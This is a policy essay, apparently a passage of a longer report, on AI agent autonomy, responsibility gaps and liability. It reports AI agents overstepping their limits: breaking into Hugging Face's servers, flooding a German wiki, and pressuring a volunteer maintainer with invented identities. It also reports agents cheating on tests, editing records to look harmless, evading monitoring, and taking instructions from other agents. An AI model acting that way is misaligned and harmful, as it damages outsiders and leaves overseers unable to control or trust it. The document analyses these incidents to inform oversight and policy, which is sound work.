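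The argument is weakest where it moves from what would benefit an ideal agent to what a trained model will do. The mathematical result on reward tampering concerns an agent that maximises its long-term reward as well as possible, and real models only approximate this. Some agents also have no goal that outlasts their current job. If the payments agent treats each invoice as a separate task, it has little to gain from staying in operation after that task. Bengio and colleagues can reply that companies are making real systems more like the ideal agent by building them to plan further ahead and pursue goals more effectively. They also accept that narrow knowledge, fewer possible actions and short planning reduce the danger. Their argument therefore applies fully to capable, general agents with wide access, and much less to a program that only handles payments from one bank account. Whether present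 models already resist correction has to be determined from experiments and observed incidents.

### Whether every step towards autonomy adds risk

The survey by Mitchell and colleagues does not provide enough evidence to claim that each increase in autonomy adds risk. They sorted statements and reasoned about them, but did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their categories also overlap. Accuracy and truthfulness share a cause, as do safety and security, so counting values does not measure risk. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* cites the survey for the same claim, but the citation adds no new data. Still, Mitchell and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a starting point, and a plausible mechanism is a reason for care before statistics exist. If the harm is large and permanent, waiting to measure accident rates would mean letting that harm happen first. This argument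 supports caution about full autonomy better than it supports a claim about every level below it.

The survey also doesn't clearly separate autonomy from capability and access. Systems higher up the five levels also have more tools and abilities, so the added danger could come from those rather than from autonomy. In the example of an agent that drains a bank account, somebody must first have connected the account. A fair test would keep the model, tools and accounts fixed and vary only how much control people have, much as Feng and colleagues do in their example of one agent at five levels.

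Such a test would probably not always favour human involvement. A planetary rover would be in more danger if it had to wait minutes for an operator's signal before avoiding a rock, and an inattentive approver can add delay without catching errors. The best reply is that autonomy, capability and access usually grow together in practice. People connect an agent to more accounts because they want it to do more by itself, and then no one is there to veto a bad action. A regulator who cannot separate the causes may reasonably treat autonomy as a sign of all of them, but a firm that can adjust them one at a time has less excuse for doing so.

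Expected harm also depends on the stakes and on whether the damage can be undone. For a job made of separate actions, it is roughly the number of actions times the chance of an error, the share of errors that no check stops, and the average unrecoverable loss per error. The payments agent makes 50,000 payments a year. If one in 100 is wrong, each error costs 500 euros and the firm recovers 90 per cent of the money, the firm loses 25,000 euros a year. An approver who catches 80 per cent of the errors would reduce this to 5,000 euros.

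Now suppose that one payment in 100,000 is a fraud for two million euros, none of it recoverable. The firm would suffer one such fraud every two years on average, an expected loss of a million euros a year. The same approver would reduce that expected loss to 200,000 euros a year. The bank's 2,000-euro cap would reduce it to 1,000 euros a year at most, even if nobody reviewed any payments. The rare, irreversible loss matters far more than the everyday error rate, and in this example a fixed limit reduces it far more than a human check does.

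Mitchell and colleagues could accept this calculation, because such a limit is itself a form of human control. They could add that speed makes harm harder to reverse, since an agent can send hundreds of payments before anyone notices the first mistake. At their top level of autonomy, the calculation may fail. If an agent can write code that gets around its limits, nobody can reliably estimate the maximum loss, and an estimate based on its past errors may leave out the outcome that matters most.

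## Checking the risk argument against incidents and experiments

Bengio and colleagues argued that a capable agent would get around limits set by humans when that helped it reach its goal. In 2026, agents acted outside their limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute. Most were being tested or trained, and none of their operators had asked them to target outsiders.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

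In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' models to see everything the models being tested could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

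METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined in. But at the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents using the message board were taking part.

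According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported soon afterwards that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models. The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Many already had the right flag by cheating, but kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

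OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to tasks that the company's models had never solved, some of which were impossible by mistake. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating.

The agents also took instructions from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real outside system. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

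OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The false entries were all small, but they show that an agent's own record can mislead an investigator who relies on it.

METR's inquiry was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some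 of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The counts of agents are probably sound as estimates. The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model, and it later paused some other training. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever models of this strength use tools in training or evaluation.

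### Cases at a British institute, on a German wiki and at Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so they did not break out of anything. But in ten runs, they took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

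In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. It stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert, told those affected, and is adding tighter network limits and live monitoring.

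AISI had misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agent understood that the people it was writing to were real. If it thought they were part of the simulation, the case is weaker evidence that the agent was willing to deceive, but stronger evidence that a test needs a boundary that works even if the agent doesn't recognise it.

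Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. The agents used the site to share answers, ways of cheating and ways of hiding the cheating. According to the software developer Simon Willison, they appear to have been doing web research against a time limit and left answers for one another to save time.

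The harm fell mainly on one volunteer. Business Today (2026) reports that for several days in June the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, and that the clean-up continued for five weeks after the edits stopped. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the press reported it. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, the company had classed it as a research finding about odd behaviour rather than a security incident. OpenAI now accepts that it must disclose more and has promised a framework for doing so.

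The same may have happened to other websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, though most finds are small and many are not independently confirmed. According to Januschewsky's *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests.

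After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had targeted real organisations during security exercises. The models' assigned goal was to find a flag in a fictional setting. Their instructions set no limits on where they could look and incorrectly stated that they had no internet access.

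A wider search found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In October Anthropic also reported that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Anthropic published the cases as part of its response, which matters because outsiders could not otherwise have learned of most of them.

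### How long people took to notice

| Case | Activity outside the limits | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 July | OpenAI alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| AISI | From 25 July | AISI alert on 28 July |
| German wiki | From May | Moderator deleting pages in June; outside researchers in late August; date for OpenAI unclear |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Not among the cases Anthropic disclosed in late July |

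OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its own role. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the attack, announced it and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. An alert about a different incident, an intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, led OpenAI to the discovery.

The problem was worse than the nine days suggest, because OpenAI staff had seen parts of it much earlier. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, the security team closed some of the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. The leaders handling the July response did not know how much the agents had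 been communicating.

More alerts alone would therefore not have been enough, because somebody also had to understand them and be authorised and willing to stop a useful experiment. In July OpenAI automatically monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and even a timely alert might have ended like the one on 27 June.

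The researchers found that activity on the wiki stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has not said when it knew. If the inference is right, the company noticed within about two months and then stayed silent for about two more.

### Whether this was a loss of control

Many commentators called the Hugging Face attack a loss of control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, cites observers who consider it the first real case of a danger researchers had long predicted. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagrees. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. On this view, the agent cheated at a set task, and the fault lay with the people who told it to hack and didn't restrict it properly.

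Several security specialists support the second half of that claim. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to disconnect the test from the outside world. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly told Booth that engineers physically disconnect high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear plants, from the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents could reach a service that was itself connected.

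Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the agents had no malicious goals. But he told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task, so it is wrong to say that the system simply did what it was told. The agents' records support him. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others with the same kind of assignment refused, so the assignment alone cannot explain their behaviour.

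Woodward's explanation also doesn't fit the wiki case well, because nobody had asked those agents to attack anything. They were looking up facts under time pressure. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that such behaviour may not be confined to hacking tests. He considers some of the agents' edits an attempt to hack the site, but OpenAI disputes this.

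Part of the dispute is about what "loss of control" means. In the strict sense, OpenAI never lost control of the agents, because it could still stop them by ending the runs. But for nine days nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to do so, so this ability did little to help Hugging Face, and in practice OpenAI had temporarily lost control.

The claim that the agents were only pursuing their task also offers limited reassurance, because the argument of Bengio and colleagues never depended on malice. Much of the conduct they predicted from ordinary goals occurred. OpenAI found that after agents had stopped working on their own tasks, they gathered passwords and access that might help the group. On the wiki, agents made backup pages when the moderator began deleting their messages. The agent at AISI edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it.

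None of this evidence shows an agent hiding a lasting goal during testing, which is the more frightening part of the argument. The agents reasoned mostly about passing a test, and investigators could read that reasoning.

### Whether agents lead one another into misconduct

Incidents are poor evidence of what caused the agents' behavior. The agents that joined the message board were often stuck on impossible tasks, so they may have been ready to cheat before they read anything there. Still, OpenAI's list of causes for the attack includes goals that agents adopted from one another. This is consistent with the behavior of the agent that dropped its objection after another agent gave the go-ahead. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

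If agents influence each other in this way, tests of one agent working alone will understate the risk from many. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 per cent of agents cheat when they work alone, but 30 per cent cheat once they have seen another agent do so. Of 1,000 agents, about ten would cheat if they worked separately, and about 300 would if they had all seen another agent cheat. To measure this influence, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks with and without contact with each other.

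### How common and how dangerous such conduct is

The known rates differ widely. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The AISI runs combined open internet access, missing filters and a hard task that was sometimes misconfigured, and most of the 19 out-of-scope actions came from one sustained effort. Anthropic's figure covers a much broader set of tests and includes only the cases its search could find. Neither figure is a rate for agents in ordinary use, where AISI has seen no clear sign of similar conduct.

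OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. This is close to a fair test of limits, because the restrictions change while the task stays the same, and the result supports those who blame the model's setting. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks over tens of thousands of runs.

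None of these figures measures the chance of a catastrophe. The known damage was limited, though Booth points out that similar conduct in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. At AISI, the worst attempts failed because people were vigilant, and the institute had no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The limited damage is somewhat reassuring for a firm deciding whether to use an agent this year, but much less so for a developer deciding what to build next, because a more capable agent might get past the people who stopped these attempts.

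### Evidence about partial control

Nobody in these cases set out to build an agent free of human control. OpenAI relied on a sandbox, Anthropic on a test it believed was closed, and AISI on a defined task and the expectation that well-trained models would stay within it. OpenAI's agents looked semi-autonomous under the checklist for a proposed system because a limit was in place. Once that limit failed with nobody watching, they were fully autonomous in practice.

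Mitchell and colleagues can cite these cases as support, since they warned that agents could override human limits, and agents did so on a large scale. But the cases also weaken the paper's alternative of building only semi-autonomous agents, because a developer would still have to make the limits hold, and OpenAI, with far more security staff than most firms, failed to do so. An opponent of the proposal could equally argue that the remedy is better containment, whatever level of autonomy a developer chooses.

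No case compares the same agent with and without a person in charge, so the record cannot show how much risk is added by deliberately removing human control. One kind of human check did work. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was outside the test, knew the project, and could refuse the code before it did any damage. OpenAI's staff on 27 June could also have stopped the agents, but they misjudged what they were looking at.

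How far these cases apply to the payments agent depends on its tools. If it can only read invoices and submit payments through one fixed function, it has few ways to act as the agents in these cases did. If its developer adds a general command tool and an internet connection to make it more useful, the firm should no longer assume that the bank's cap limits every loss, because the agent could do harm outside the payment system.

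## Finding out who could answer for the agent's actions

Someone harmed by the payments agent would want compensation, an explanation and perhaps an admission of fault. Some opponents of full autonomy argue that nobody could fairly take the blame, and that agents should therefore not act without human control where serious harm is possible. If they are right, the need for accountability limits how autonomous an agent may be, even if it rarely fails.

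### The argument and where it comes from

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a fully autonomous agent does.
3. When a harm is serious, somebody must be responsible for it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use a fully autonomous agent where it could do serious harm.

The first two steps come from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Normally, a manufacturer describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn while they work, which creates a "responsibility gap". In one example, a lift system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the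 executive miss an important meeting. No operator gave that command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The error isn't a sign of bad workmanship either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

He does not take the fourth step. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot do their work, and he wants moral practice and the law to adapt.

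Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for the third step and for a prohibition, but only on weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and could not predict what the machine would learn. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear the blame. He holds that the least an army owes its enemies is a person who answers for each death. This demand for respect resembles the objections that letting machines decide certain matters at all violates human dignity.

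### Whether control and foresight are really missing

Full autonomy removes control over a run, but somebody still decides whether to start it and what the agent can access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a password problem while working in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Nobody told the agent to do this, but somebody had left a key with that much power where the agent could find it, and somebody had connected the agent to those files. These people controlled the conditions for the accident, though not the deletion itself.

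Foresight is also a matter of degree. A finance director can predict that some invoice will eventually fool the payments agent without knowing which one. Matthias considers this statistical knowledge useless for assigning responsibility because it doesn't rule out any particular error, but that standard is too strict. A driver who knows the brakes sometimes fail is to blame for driving the car, even without knowing when they will fail. Ignorance is also becoming a weaker excuse. Jorge Monroy, a litigation consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

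Sparrow anticipates this reply. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts the comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but not for future ones that would choose targets for reasons of their own. The dispute is about whether the person who set a machine going is still responsible for harm that results from the machine's choice. Unpredictability alone does not seem enough to remove that responsibility, and it is unclear whether today's agents also act for reasons of their own.

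The first two premises therefore fail in many ordinary cases, because somebody is to blame for taking a foolish risk with an agent. They are more plausible when everyone was careful. Suppose a firm tests its agent, limits its access and watches it closely, and the agent still harms a stranger in a way nobody had reason to expect. The firm may have to pay compensation, but nobody has done anything wrong.

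### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why an obvious remedy, putting a person in charge of each agent, can make matters worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

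Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, who had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that started it. She finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and raises the same concern about the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

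A few well-known accidents show that putting a supervisor's name on a form doesn't make the supervisor responsible in the sense of the first premise, though they can't show how often this happens. They also complicate the idea of a responsibility gap, because people usually find somebody to blame after a real accident. The danger is that they blame the wrong person.

### Paying, explaining and being at fault

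The word "responsible" in the third premise covers three demands. Liability is about who pays, accountability is about who must explain what happened, and blame is about who did wrong. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles that distinguishes a responsibility gap for each.

Liability is the easiest gap to close. Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain harms even after taking every reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work. Neither rule requires control over the particular act, so the first premise is false for liability. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference. He does mention taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are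 nobody's fault. Liability is still limited by what the liable party can pay, and a company with assets of five million euros cannot pay for damage of 500 million.

Accountability requires records, somebody who can interpret them and a duty to answer. A firm can arrange all three for an agent it does not control minute by minute, but it has to set them up deliberately. Hugging Face had nobody to ask for an explanation until OpenAI discovered its own role in the July attack.

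Blame is the hardest to arrange, because a legislature can make a director pay for what another party did but cannot make the director guilty of it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. If that person was free to refuse, this "blank check" weakens Sparrow's objection that punishing the officer would be unfair. It also gives the person a strong reason to be careful, but it does not make an unforeseeable accident that person's wrongdoing.

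In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, if responsibility can be traced to a person, that person can answer for the harm. If it can't, there is no suitable target, and the demand for one is confused. This is a good reply to someone who insists on finding a culprit after a pure accident, but it is less convincing before deployment. A person at risk from an agent can reasonably object to an arrangement in which nobody would be to blame for harming them, just as they could object to a factory that hid its owner's name.

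Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. When a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, any choice wrongs somebody, and the doctor who chooses carries that burden. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden, but only if nobody then blames a person for the result. Danaher limits this claim to some choices of this kind. His argument doesn't apply to an agent that deletes a database or pays a fraudster, because no such dilemma forced the error.

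The third premise is too strong. People accept many serious accidents for which nobody is to blame, and Sparrow accepts that they happen in war too. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. A more defensible premise is that people should not adopt a practice if there will typically be nobody to answer for the serious harms it causes.

A highly autonomous agent can satisfy this version if people have accepted the duties that go with using it, so the version sets no fixed limit on autonomy. It rules out deploying an agent that nobody could trace or explain. It applies most strongly where an agent could kill, because compensation cannot replace the victim, and relatives have a claim to know why the victim died and who was at fault. For a misdirected payment, compensation meets most of the demand.

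### The law at the end of 2026

Courts have so far refused to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer brought a claim to a British Columbia tribunal after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline in effect claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to Dentons' *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* gives the award as 650.88 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

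The principle is older than language models. A commentary on *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) compares it with an American decision that bound an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. The American court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Matthias denies that this is true of learning machines, so the old result needs a new justification. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* justifies it on the grounds that the business chooses to use the chatbot and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell which of the chatbot's promises the business has authorised.

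In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost of chatbots' invented answers.

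Most of these disputes concern what a system told people. The law is less settled for agents that act. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for agents that harm consumers as "wide open". A stranger who sues for negligence generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether that test is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Under that test, a careful firm could expose strangers to a known danger and owe them nothing.

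A user's permission may not protect an agent's developer either. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser agent can shop for its users, and won a preliminary injunction, which is not a final judgment. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, see the case as forming a standard that requires both the user and the platform to authorise an agent.

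The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the European Union has had special rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, will then count as a product, and its commercial suppliers will be liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put its implementing bill to parliament.

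These rules help only some victims. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. A separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the Commission withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that the debate now includes harm done during testing, before a product is on sale. The attack on Hugging Face caused harm of this kind.

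A bipartisan group of US senators wants the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has developers decide who inside the company is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Clearly assigned responsibilities might have helped at OpenAI when staff let a test continue after the June alarm.

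### Compulsory insurance and agents that identify themselves

Liability is worth little to a victim if the liable party has no money. Many countries therefore require drivers to carry insurance, and a legislature could do the same for firms that deploy agents. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the EU did not adopt it.

Insurance can also reward caution. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the payments agent loses 250,000 euros to fraud once in ten years. An insurer would have to charge more than 25,000 euros a year to cover that risk. With the bank's 2,000-euro cap, the largest possible loss on one payment would fall by more than 99 per cent, and the insurer could charge much less. The firm would have a financial reason to keep the cap even before anyone suffered a loss.

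Insurers need reliable loss figures to set premiums, but the known rates of misconduct by agents vary too widely to provide them. Many firms also use the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer may respond by excluding agents from coverage or capping its payments, and would certainly cap them for a catastrophe. Insurance determines only who pays for harm, but it is still a sensible condition for deploying an agent that could harm strangers.

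A victim also has to know whose agent caused the harm. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents state their purpose and the person or organisation that authorised them. Their main aim is to give agents more access to websites, but with the same information, the moderator of the German wiki would have known whom to contact. Websites could not rely on an agent's own statement, since an agent in AISI's tests invented several identities. They would need a credential that they could check and the agent could not forge.

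### A fraudulent payment of 250,000 euros

Suppose the firm has ordered a machine for 250,000 euros, and its payments agent can pay any amount without approval. A fraudster sends a convincing copy of the supplier's invoice with a new account number. The agent matches the invoice to the order and pays. Two weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money.

| Candidate | Paying | Explaining | Fault |
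|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Unlikely, unless a contract or a court requires it | What it knew about the model's weakness to forged documents | If it hid a serious weakness |
| Scaffold author | Up to any limit in the contract | Why the agent accepted a new account number | If it left out an obvious check or misdescribed the product |
| Deploying firm | Most or all of the loss at first | Who switched off approval, and on what evidence | If it ran the agent without testing or limits |
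| Payee | All of it, if anyone can find the money | In court, if caught | Deliberate fraud |

The firm will probably still owe the supplier, and *Moffatt* suggests that blaming the agent would not free it from the debt. It may have trouble recovering the loss from anyone else. The new EU rules do not cover lost money. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard contracts limit a vendor's damages to 12 months of fees. If the scaffold's author charges 2,000 euros a month, the firm could recover at most 24,000 euros from the author and would bear the other 226,000.

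The fraudster did wrong on purpose, so there is someone to blame here. The finance director may also be at fault for allowing payments of that size without a check. If the agent had been carefully tested and had instead paid the wrong account through its own error, there might be nobody to blame. But the firm would have lost its own money on a risk it chose, which is hardly a reason to forbid the agent. The objection is much more serious if the agent pays out money the firm holds for its clients, who never accepted that risk.

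The firm could appoint a clerk to approve all 200 payments a day. If the clerk had only seconds for each one and could not phone suppliers, the clerk would mainly serve as someone to blame.

### Questions to settle before deployment

1. Who decides that the agent may act alone, and can that person refuse without being overruled by somebody who bears none of the consequences?
2. Who pays a stranger for the worst plausible harm? Check the payer's assets, the insurance exclusions and any limit in the vendor's contract.
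3. What record will show what the agent did and why? Keep it where the agent cannot edit it, and name somebody who can explain it.
4. Can an outsider identify the agent's owner and reach a person who is able to stop it?
5. Whom would the public blame after an accident? If that person could not have prevented it, give them the power to do so or move the responsibility to somebody who has it.
6. What serious harm would still leave nobody to answer for it? If the agent could kill people, or cause losses to strangers that nobody could repay, block that action or do not deploy the agent.

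## Testing whether human oversight would change anything

A clerk who approves each of the 200 daily payments would make the payments agent technically semi-autonomous. Opponents of a ban on full autonomy object that such a ban would often protect only nominal oversight, in which a person is formally in charge but cannot change the outcome. Whether the objection is right depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes, which researchers have measured.

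### How experts treat a machine's advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

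Those figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured unaided accuracy. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline. The same review reports that explaining the machine's reasoning does not reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

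However, doctors do not always copy the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of doctors who did not. But the comparison does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

### How people check an agent's actions

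An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, and each refusal delays work the user wants done. Three studies from 2026 planted problems and measured how often people intervened.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The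 participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

| Study | What people had to stop | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden faults in code | 39% |
| Yan, participants who approved every action | Actions beyond the task | 59.6% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, each described in plain language, and some of the actions were fairly harmless. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Anthropic sells the automatic check that it compared with human approval. Its testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a careful owner might do better. Fatigue seems to matter too, as the testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a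 session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

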